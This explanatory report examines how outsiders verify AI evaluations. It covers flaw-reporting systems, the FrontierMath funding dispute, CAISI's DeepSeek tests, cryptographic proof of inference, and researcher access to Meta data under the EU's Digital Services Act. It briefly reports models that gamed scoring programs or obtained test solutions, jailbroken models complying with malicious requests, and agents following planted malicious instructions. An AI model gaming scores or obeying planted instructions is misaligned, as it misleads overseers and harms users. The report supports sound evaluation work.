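Security researchers have long had shared systems for reporting software flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and others, called for something similar for AI, with standard report forms, company programmes that accept more than security flaws, and a way to pass each report to everyone affected. A flaw in one model often exists in others. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, had to notify four companies about the same problem.

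Longpre and several of the same researchers have since built such a system. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, first compared 12 existing systems run by AI companies, security bodies and incident databases. One form had 7 fields and another had 53, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

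FLARE-AI starts with a few questions about the type of problem and then shows only the fields that apply, six of which are compulsory. The researcher gets a standard report and a list of the companies, security bodies and databases that should receive it. The designers consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When they released it in July 2026, it was still a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Recipients have no duty to fix anything. FLARE-AI would have saved Ahmed and colleagues some paperwork but would not have made the companies act within the 90 days.

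### Open-weight models as a substitute

Researchers can avoid many of these obstacles by studying open-weight models, since they run their own copy and no company can close their account. But they may still have to accept a licence. Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation, which would be awkward for research like that of Ahmed and colleagues.

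Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months in early December. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Both estimates compare open-weight models with released closed models, so the gap to companies' in-house models is larger.

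Academics usually take longer than three months to publish. Cheng and colleagues posted their preprint in October 2025, and *Science* published the final version more than five months later. For learning what models can do in general, a study of the latest open-weight model may be more up to date when published than a closed-model study that began six months earlier.

A model's capability is a poor predictor of its faults, though. Ahmed and colleagues recovered 96 per cent of a book's text from one closed model and 4 per cent of the same book from another, so no single open-weight model could have represented both. Companies use different training data, safeguards and filters, and an outsider who studies Kimi learns nothing about the filters around Claude. Ahmed and colleagues caution that results from open-weight models don't automatically apply to commercial products.

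Open-weight models are more useful for developing methods and deciding where to look. Ahmed and colleagues chose most of their books from an earlier study of Llama 3.1 70B, then tested the commercial models. Most of the auditing games described earlier also used open-weight models. Working with open models is best suited to researchers who can afford the hardware, and the largest models need a lot of it.

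### The case against broad access

Critics can fairly say that outside research varies in quality. A company's safety staff may spend days on a report that turns out to describe an old model version or a harmless quirk, or to rest on a misunderstanding. Even a good paper can contain errors, like the conflicting simulation results in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. But readers can spot that conflict for themselves, unlike the setup error in UK AISI's test. Standard forms that ask for the model version and the steps to reproduce a fault would filter out some weak reports.

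Many groups will find the same things, and as the earlier calculation with forty groups showed, this overlap can cancel much of the benefit of having more examiners. But some duplication is useful, because if five groups find a fault independently, the company learns that it is real and that criminals could probably find it too. A shared reporting system could prevent most of the waste, which comes from each group filling in a dozen forms.

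The most serious objection is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher, and that a published method can help people with worse motives. Longpre and colleagues reply that their safe harbour protects people based on what they did, not their job title, so a court or reviewer can refuse to protect a criminal. That is a good answer for public products, which criminals can already use, but a bad one for helpful-only models, where a judgement after the event may come too late. The safe harbour proposal doesn't ask for access to helpful-only models.

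Publishing a method can do harm even when everyone follows the rules. Ahmed and colleagues' technique still worked on some systems when they published it. The harm was small because the models were reciting Harry Potter, which is easier to buy or borrow. If the models had been reciting instructions for making a pathogen, 90 days' notice would not have justified publishing the technique while it still worked.

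## Reproducing results made under confidentiality: FrontierMath and the DeepSeek tests

Publishing a method carries risks, but it lets other researchers check whether a finding is true. Checking is much harder when the evaluator used secret questions, confidential records or a model that nobody else can run. There are three ways to do it:

- A reanalysis goes back over the model's saved answers and scores them again.
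- A repeat test puts the same questions to the same version of the model.
- A replication tests the same claim with different questions or methods.

Reanalysis and repeat tests are both forms of reproduction, but reanalysis can find mistakes that a repeat test would miss. CAISI used an AI tool to search the logs of its old agent tests, in which models carry out tasks with other software. It found cases where a model had got hold of the solution and others where a model had gamed the scoring program instead of doing the task. Running those tests again could have produced the same inflated scores.

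Repeat tests rarely give identical results. A language model normally picks its words partly at random. An evaluator can make it always pick the most likely next fragment of text, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the answers can still vary. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the chips add numbers, which can change the rounding errors. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its scores on two runs conducted honestly would differ by more than 14 percentage points about one time in twenty. The scores would hardly differ if it got the same questions right every time.

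Secrecy and withdrawn models block different checks:

| Obstacle | Reanalysis | Repeat test | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement covering the records | Blocked | Possible if the questions and the model are public | Possible if outsiders can use the model |
| Secret test set | Blocked, because outsiders can't judge the grading | Blocked | Possible with new questions |
| Withdrawn model version | Possible if someone saved and shared the answers | Blocked | Possible only on other versions |

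Under some confidentiality agreements, outsiders can neither reanalyse the evidence nor collect it again. METR's redacted evidence on Anthropic's research speed is one example.

### OpenAI's score on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, which it had not yet released, had solved more than 25 per cent of them. Earlier models had solved about 2 per cent. Epoch had presented the benchmark a month before without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it.

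Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the problems and solutions, apart from a planned holdout set. Epoch can test any company's model and publish the score, but it can't share the questions without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it received only ahead of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about the arrangement. Under the contract, Epoch could have told them that an AI company was the sponsor, and it accepted that it should have been more open with them.

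A LessWrong thread, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to this. Epoch replied there that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, and one commenter advised getting that in writing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout set. The forum user bruce pointed out in *bruce's Shortform* that the holdout set did not yet exist.

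OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch measured its FrontierMath score at about 10 per cent. There are several innocent explanations for this result, although it looks damning.

The released o3 was not the same model OpenAI had tested in December. OpenAI had also used a lot of computing power for its test. With more computing power, a model can reason for longer, or attempt a problem many times and submit its most common answer. Submitting the most common answer helps when the right answers agree and the wrong ones are scattered.

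The questions also differed. OpenAI had used a version of the benchmark with 180 problems, and Epoch used a later one with 290. The problems vary widely in difficulty, so a different mix could change the score a lot, but it can't easily explain the whole gap. A score of 25 per cent on 180 problems means 45 solved. If the later version contained all the old problems, and o3 solved the same 45 but none of the 110 new ones, it would still have scored 15.5 per cent. The rest of the gap probably comes from the change of model, the computing power or both.

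Some people suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems. The low score in April is, if anything, weak evidence against this, because Epoch's test included many problems that OpenAI had, and a model that had memorised the answers should have done well on them. A company can also benefit from having the questions without training on them, for example by trying several settings and keeping the one that scores best, much as companies did on Chatbot Arena.

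Epoch's April test was a replication. Outsiders could not reanalyse OpenAI's December answers or repeat the test on the December model, because OpenAI had published neither. Epoch's 10 per cent score therefore doesn't refute OpenAI's 25 per cent, but it does show that people who used o3 after reading the announcement were getting a model that did much worse on these problems under more ordinary conditions.

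Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It also set aside 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. OpenAI could still hire mathematicians to solve them, but that would almost certainly be deliberate. Fifty problems are also enough to detect a large exaggeration. A model able to solve 25 per cent of such problems would have less than a 1 per cent chance of getting five or fewer right.

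By 2026, o3's score of 10 or 25 per cent was of little use in judging the best models, which had become far better at mathematics. When CAISI tested GPT-5.5 that spring, it scored between 96 and 100 per cent on three sets of competition problems. Tests like those can no longer separate the leading models, so harder problems have become more valuable. OpenAI has paid Epoch to write some that are harder still. But under the terms Epoch described, CAISI or a university would still need OpenAI's permission to obtain the original 300 problems and run the test itself.

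### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

Open-weight models should be much easier to check. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three of them, all from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

- The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
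- One American model cost 35 per cent less on average for a similar level of performance.
- With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.
- Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.
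- The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summed this up as "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." A few months later, CAISI published less one-sided scores in a report on another Chinese model. The table gives some of these scores as percentages of tasks solved. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed models, and gpt-oss is OpenAI's open-weight model.

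| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |

The best American model was far ahead at hacking but barely ahead on general knowledge. DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks that CAISI listed. Lutnick's summary would have misled someone choosing between an American and a Chinese open-weight model in 2025, at least about ability.

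CAISI ran downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's online service, as Ticong (2025) noted in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the public benchmarks on those models and on gpt-oss. The results for GPT-5 and Opus 4 will become harder to check once the companies retire those versions.

Other parts were never open to outsiders. Some of the 19 benchmarks were private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. By December 2025 CAISI had also expanded the set of questions in its test of political narratives, and it warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with the old ones.

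In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the developer Eric Hartford called CAISI's evaluation a political hit piece. He objected that nobody could verify results from secret benchmarks and that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias. He also objected that it had counted local downloads of the models while warning about national security, although a model running on someone's own computer sends nothing to China. Hartford makes uncensored models, so he is hardly neutral. He wrongly says that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, when it included gpt-oss. He also describes the finding on cost as a claim about the price per token, but it concerned the cost of reaching similar performance.

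His point about secret benchmarks is fair, but it doesn't apply to the jailbreak result, which is the most alarming of the headline figures. Anyone could test that claim by downloading the model and trying a well-known jailbreak. The complaint about American bias is also reasonable. A test that looks only for Chinese propaganda can show that Chinese models repeat more of it, but not that American models are more truthful about politics in general.

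Nobody seems to have published a rerun of CAISI's whole evaluation. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) came out six months earlier and was a different test, which used METR's own tasks to measure how well one of the models could act autonomously. The lack of a rerun isn't surprising, because running 19 benchmarks on seven models is expensive, a researcher gets little credit for confirming a government's numbers, and DeepSeek would have released a better model by the time the rerun was finished.

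### How far evaluators disagree

CAISI's next major DeepSeek evaluation, of V4 Pro in April 2026, was more careful. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and published its settings. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science test to rule out errors in how it had set up the model. It concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with models only two months old.

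The difference came largely from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On SWE-Bench Verified, whose questions are public, V4 scored 74 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private, V4 scored 44 and Opus 4.6 scored 60. The wider gap on PortBench could be because DeepSeek tuned its model to public tests, or because PortBench happens to measure something that V4 is bad at. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing PortBench, and CAISI has promised a fuller description.

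CAISI combined its scores using a method from educational testing, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question:

P(model i solves task j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task where V4 had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

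The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared CAISI's chart with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. The index is a useful replication because it also shows a gap between American and Chinese models, but the gap stays fairly steady instead of widening as it does in CAISI's chart. Both could be right. CAISI's formula gives each model a single level of ability, although V4 was almost as good as GPT-5.5 at mathematics and far worse at hacking, so an index that gave more weight to mathematics would show a smaller gap.

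Evaluators can get different scores with the same questions. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it gives models different instructions, software and limits on how much they can write. A reader who saw only one evaluator's score could not tell how much it depended on these choices.

### Second evaluators and joint tests

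A second evaluator with the same access as the first can reanalyze the results and, if the company still has the model, repeat the test. Neither requires the company to publish anything.

National institutes could do this for one another, but so far they have mostly worked together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the two institutes' shared conclusion that the Chinese model was well behind the latest frontier models. Working together saves effort and can catch mistakes before publication, but a shared conclusion shows little about how far the institutes' results would differ if they worked independently. To find out, each would have to run the test on its own and publish its score before they discussed the differences.

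NIST announced that the institutes' international network has published a list of key practices and open questions on measurement. Common practices should remove some accidental differences between evaluators. But if the institutes all follow the same flawed practice, they will get the same wrong answer, and their agreement will make it seem more credible.

CAISI has been mostly silent since June but has still published some work on Chinese models. It found that publicly available attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released that month, so not all Chinese or open-weight models share the weakness it found in DeepSeek in 2025. Because the weights and the attacks are public, other researchers could repeat that part of the test without asking permission.

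### Publishing a test spoils it

Evaluators could solve most of these problems by publishing their questions, but developers might then train on them. If they stay secret, outsiders can't check whether the questions are sensible or the marking is right.

One compromise is to split the questions at random, publish half and keep the other half secret. Outsiders can repeat the test on the public half. If a model does much better on that half, it has probably seen the questions. Random splitting avoids the problem with PortBench, because the halves should differ in difficulty only by chance. With 150 questions in each half and a score of around 50 per cent, a gap of more than about 11 points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

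Someone has to keep the secret half, and it should not be a company whose models take the test. A neutral keeper could rerun the test for anyone who doubted a result. It could also publish old questions once they were no longer useful for testing, so that researchers could reanalyze the original answers if someone had saved them.

Even a neutral organization that holds confidential test questions can expose them by using them, because testing a closed model normally requires sending the questions to the company's servers. The ARC Prize Foundation calls one of its sets of reasoning puzzles "semi-private" because a limited number of outsiders may have seen it. Evaluators can avoid this problem with an open-weight model by running it on their own machines.

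Withdrawn models need a different solution. If companies kept every version they had made public claims about, an evaluator could repeat a test years later, provided it also had the original system prompt, filters and software. Storing the weights is cheap, but keeping a model available to the public ties up expensive chips, so companies would only need to start an old version when an approved evaluator asked for it. An archived copy of the December o3, with OpenAI's original test settings, would have let Epoch settle most of the argument about the 25 per cent.

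### Audit cards

Some of the confusion over FrontierMath was unrelated to trade secrets. In 2025 Leon Staufer and colleagues found that most existing evaluation reports left out important context, such as conflicts of interest and the type of access. They proposed adding "audit cards", short standard statements of who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work.

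An audit card for o3's score could have stated that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and held most of the answers, that the model was an unreleased version, and how much computing power the test had used. An audit card helps readers see which of the three checks is possible and helps researchers choose comparable conditions for a replication. However, it doesn't restore any of the checks, and it relies on the honesty of whoever fills it in.

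### Secure computing environments

A secure computing environment lets an evaluator run a secret test on a company's secret model without either side seeing the other's material. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes one approach, confidential computing, which uses security features of modern processors and some AI chips. The chip measures the loaded software and signs the result, which a checker compares with the software both sides approved. If they match, and only the score leaves the machine, the company doesn't learn the questions and the evaluator can't copy the weights.

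This would restore the repeat test for secret questions and closed models, as long as the company still had the right version. It could also allow a reanalysis if the sealed environment kept the answers. The people involved have to trust the chip's maker, and the security does not prevent them from running a bad test. NIST has announced a related programme that will give researchers a "sequestered testbed environment" for evaluations.

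### Proving which model answered

An evaluator who tests a model through an API normally can't tell whether the company is running the model it claims. A cryptographic proof can verify this without revealing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that the company built with academic collaborators and released as open-source software in November.

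The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, which commits it to that exact model without revealing anything about the weights. For each answer, it then produces a proof that those weights generated the text. The checker needs only the fingerprint and the proof. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, mentions that evaluators could use this to confirm they had tested the model customers get.

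The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that making the fingerprint took about 39 minutes. One high-end chip then produced proofs at about 110 tokens a second, and checking a proof for a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Producing the proofs took roughly 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally.

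That takes too much computing time for every customer's chat, but it might be acceptable for an evaluation. At those speeds, a test with 1,000 requests of that length would take one chip about 2.6 hours to prove and an ordinary processor under five hours to check. A reasoning model may write fifty times as much for a hard mathematics problem, so proving the test would take one chip more than five days if the time rose in proportion.

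FlashProve can make a repeat test trustworthy by showing that the model hasn't changed. Suppose OpenAI had published a fingerprint of o3 in December 2024. Epoch could have asked in April for proof that the released model matched it, which OpenAI could have supplied only if the weights were the same. The proof would not have shown whether OpenAI had trained on the problems, or how many attempts it had discarded before announcing a score. FlashProve also can't restore access to a version that the company has stopped running.

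The software needs checking too. The team wrote machine-checked proofs that the protocol is sound, but according to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the proofs and the working code all match. A simpler approach may be good enough for many evaluations. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes checking a random sample of the computation instead of all of it. If a provider had falsified 1 per cent of the steps that could be sampled, 300 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

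Similar mathematics can also help with reanalysis. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a developer commits to its weights and training data and proves that the weights came from that data. An outsider can then ask whether the data contains a certain copyrighted book, for example, and get an answer with a proof that it is correct. Such a query could also reveal whether a company had trained on a benchmark's questions. But the researchers demonstrated the system on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, and proving how a company trained a frontier model would take vastly more computation.

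## Academics inside Meta: the 2020 election studies and Europe's researcher access law

Academics have had deeper access to social media companies than to AI companies, which have given their deepest access to governments and contractors. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let a team of professors run experiments on users' feeds during the 2020 US election. Since October 2025, a European law has let regulators vet researchers and order the largest platforms to share internal data with those they approve, even if the company dislikes the project.

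### How the partnership worked

Meta began the project with two political communication scholars, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University. Stroud and Tucker then picked 15 more academics, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). The pool was small because it was limited to people already connected to Social Science One, an earlier scheme for sharing Meta's data. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor who observed the project for three years, says you could argue that Meta had pre-vetted them, but adds that some were longtime critics of the company.

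Meta paid for the research, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later paper from the project. The academics took no money from the company, which limited their access. Professors who work with social media companies often become temporary employees to handle raw data, but this team refused, so Meta's researchers kept the records of individual users. The academics checked the code and watched over a shared screen as Meta's staff ran it. For data on the whole platform, they saw only totals and averages, according to UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023).

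The academics had much more control over the text than METR had at Anthropic. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), one of the project's first papers, states that the lead academics had the final say on the analysis and the manuscript, and that Meta could not block any result. Meta could still object on privacy or legal grounds. It also refused to let the academics design new feed features and test whether they reduced polarisation.

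The team preregistered its studies, filing its hypotheses, measurements and planned analysis before it had the data. This stops researchers from trying many analyses and reporting only the striking ones. Nyhan and colleagues, for example, made 272 estimates of how their experiment affected the main political attitudes of particular subgroups. At the usual 5 per cent standard, about 14 of these would look significant by chance even if the experiment had no effect. The researchers had committed to all 272 estimates and to a correction for chance findings, so they could not pick out those 14. They reported that none was significant.

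### Replacing the ranked feed

Facebook and Instagram normally use an algorithm to choose which posts a person sees first. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of replacing this feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. They began recruiting American adults in August 2020 through invitations at the top of their feeds, and the final sample included more than 20,000 users of each platform. They randomly assigned some participants to the chronological feed and left the others with the algorithmic one from 24 September to 23 December. Participants agreed to share their activity on the platforms and answered up to five surveys.

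The chronological feed cut people's time on the platform by about a fifth. They spent 37 per cent more time there than the average American user, compared with 73 per cent more for people with the ranked feed, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Some people with the chronological feed went to TikTok and YouTube instead.

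It also changed what people saw. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. The share from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 per cent, but the share from sources on the other side also fell, from 20.7 to 18.7 per cent.

The researchers had expected the chronological feed to reduce polarisation, both in people's views on issues and in their dislike of the other party. They found no significant change in either, or in how much people knew about the election or took part in politics.

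Guess and colleagues suggested that three months might be too short, and that the ranking still affected people indirectly, through friends who shared posts the algorithm had shown them. A later experiment on X points to another explanation. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes how Gauthier and colleagues switched users between the two kinds of feed for seven weeks. Moving people to the ranked feed made their political opinions more conservative, but moving people off it had no comparable effect. One reason was that the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after leaving it. If Facebook's algorithm had changed people's opinions in the same way before 2020, switching it off for three months would not have shown this.

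### The emergency changes

Meta changed the ranked feed while the experiment was running. Around the election it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit false claims of voter fraud, and the paper by Guess and colleagues did not mention them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues used a separate Facebook dataset to estimate the measures' effect. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24 per cent lower than at other times. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argued that the emergency measures might account for a considerable part of this gap, and that readers could wrongly credit the ordinary algorithm.

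A rough calculation suggests that the measures could explain less than a quarter of the gap. Suppose untrustworthy sources supplied 100 of every 1,000 posts in the chronological feed and, at 41 per cent fewer, 59 in the ranked one. The emergency period covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the measures cut the ranked feed's figure by 24 per cent on those days and did not affect the chronological feed, the ordinary algorithm would have averaged about 68, which is still 32 per cent fewer than the chronological feed. However, the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of false stories after the election may have hidden a larger effect.

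The measures may matter more for the finding on attitudes, which got most of the publicity. For over half of the experiment, participants with the ranked feed had a version that Meta had adjusted to show less misinformation. The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues ran on the same dates, and all its main attitude surveys came after the election. We can't learn from either experiment how the ordinary feed would have affected people's politics in those weeks.

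The original authors replied that their results concerned the algorithm Facebook used at the time, and that their paper had warned that a different ranking system might change the results. They stood by their overall conclusions. The paper did include that warning, but a reader would not have guessed from it that the ranking had changed halfway through.

A dated list of the 63 changes would do much to settle this, because researchers could compare the two groups before and after each one. The public still doesn't know when most of them took effect or what each did. Bagchi and colleagues learned about the measures from press reports and a congressional inquiry into the attack on the Capitol, and they used a dataset that Meta had shared with academics but had not updated since 2022. It is also unclear how much the academics inside the project knew. Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook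 had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

Preregistration did not help here because it bound only the researchers, not the company. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a platform could change its algorithm to look better if it knew it was being studied. There is no evidence that Meta acted for that reason, and it had an obvious other reason to fight misinformation after a disputed election, but outsiders could not rule it out.

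Outsiders can at least reanalyse some of the evidence. A data archive at the University of Michigan holds de-identified records from the project, and academics can use them in a secure online environment to check the findings or study elections. They can't repeat the experiment, because the election is over and the feed has changed since 2020.

### "Independence by permission"

Wagner sat through more than 500 hours of meetings and could read the team's drafts and many of its emails. In a 2023 interview, Hendrix's *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he called the studies rigorous and trustworthy but said the project should not be a model for others. The academics were independent only because Meta allowed it, which he called "independence by permission". Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* quotes his published commentary,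 which concludes that such independence "is not independent at all".

That is a little harsh on a project in which the company could not veto results, but Wagner's examples show that Meta still controlled what data and information the academics received. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said that they could have used network data, and that another team had a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

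Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the feed experiments first. They told Wagner these papers were the least likely to show large effects. They were also the quickest to analyse, so the advice may have been sincere. Either way, the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the papers added to evidence that the platforms' main features did not "alone" cause it. Wagner thought Clegg's claims went beyond the findings, and that hardly anyone had said social media was the only cause.

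Some researchers now run experiments on platforms without the company's cooperation. The Decoder reports that one team used a technical workaround to alter the feeds of 1,256 X users in 2024. When the researchers filtered out hostile partisan posts, participants felt less negative about the other party. This approach gives academics control over the experiment, but it can't show them the platform's own data or why it ranks posts as it does.

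### How Article 40 works

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and places extra duties on those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 gives academics a legal route to these companies' internal data. The route opened on 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's more detailed rules, known as a delegated act, took effect.

1. A researcher applies to a national authority called a Digital Services Coordinator, describing the data, the research question, the funding and the security measures. The application can go to the coordinator in the researcher's own country for a first assessment, but the coordinator where the platform is established makes the decision. For most of the American platforms, this is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.
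2. The coordinator vets the researcher and the project, normally within 80 working days. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, be able to protect the data and promise to publish the results free of charge. The project must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, children or fundamental rights. The data must also be necessary and proportionate, as Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains.
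3. If the application passes, the coordinator sends the company a formal request with a deadline.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, and the coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

A company can object only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request. The trade secrets ground is broad, but the regulator decides whether it applies. By contrast, when Anthropic refused to show a parliamentary committee METR's full assessment, the company itself decided what counted as secret.

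The coordinator may let researchers download less sensitive data but require them to analyze private or commercially valuable records in a secure environment, without taking the data away. Companies must also publish an overview of the data they hold, which should make confusion like that over Meta's network data less likely.

Most journalists don't qualify for vetted access, because applicants must be affiliated with a research organisation. A separate part of Article 40 lets a wider group, including nonprofits, study data that is already public on a platform.

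### The first year

There seems to be no public count of the requests the coordinators have received or granted. Someone who applied on the first day could have waited until late February 2026 for a decision, and the company could then have objected. Academics also need time to analyse the data and get through peer review, so a lack of well-known findings by December 2026 would not prove much.

The early signs are mixed at best. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), by researchers who took part in an 18-month pilot with regulators, reports that significant barriers remain in practice. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, finds that the law never defines "data" and that companies interpret the word narrowly to mean prepared sets of anonymous statistics. A researcher who wants the text of people's posts may therefore get counts instead.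 Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, cite findings that platforms rejected or delayed applications without clear reasons, though those findings predate the delegated act.

Enforcement so far has concerned public data, the easier kind. In October 2025 the Commission made a preliminary finding against Meta and TikTok over such data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, and told the company to submit a plan to fix this. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved an action plan from X in July 2026. If it takes years to get companies to hand over posts that anyone can see, they will probably resist requests for internal records at least as hard. Casas, Dagher and O'Loughlin argue in *How do we get platforms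 to share data with independent researchers?* (2025) that platforms have strong incentives to comply only partially, whatever the law says.

### What would carry over to frontier models

Parts of the law may soon apply directly to an AI company. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* that the law has no category for AI services, so the Commission had to base the designation on the product's search function. The extra duties begin four months after designation. A vetted academic could then request data on, for instance, how ChatGPT answered people's questions about an election. Records of what people ask a chatbot are much like records of what they do on Facebook, so the DSA's privacy safeguards would suit them well.

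The safeguards for platform data are poorly suited to model weights. Platform data is dangerous mainly because it reveals information about the people in the records. A company can reduce that danger by removing names, combining records or asking users for consent, and still leave something worth studying. Weights give whoever holds them a capability, so their theft endangers people who aren't in any records. No equivalent of removing names would make the weights of a powerful hacking model safe to hand over while leaving the model intact. The secure environment is still useful for weights, since it resembles the controlled interfaces that Casper and colleagues propose, but it would have to keep out state-backed thieves as well as protect privacy.

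The vetting would also need to change. A Digital Services Coordinator checks that researchers are independent and can protect personal data. It does not investigate whether they have ties to a hostile intelligence service, and a media regulator is poorly placed to judge whether an experiment on a helpful-only model is too dangerous. A body with cleared staff could advise on those questions without choosing the researchers or their topics.

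Article 40's division of power would be a more useful model for AI than its privacy rules. A public authority picks the researchers, the company can object only on a few grounds and by a deadline, and the researchers must publish. Most of the AI arrangements described so far let the company decide who does the research, what it can object to, or whether the results are published. The trade secrets objection would need tighter wording, though, or an AI company could use it as broadly as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

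The dispute over the emergency measures applies more directly to AI, because outsiders who test a chatbot over several weeks also face unannounced changes. Requiring developers to keep a dated log of changes to the model and its filters, and to show it to the researchers, would take little effort and reveal few secrets. AI researchers could also repeat a test on an archived model, which Guess and colleagues can't do with the Facebook of 2020.

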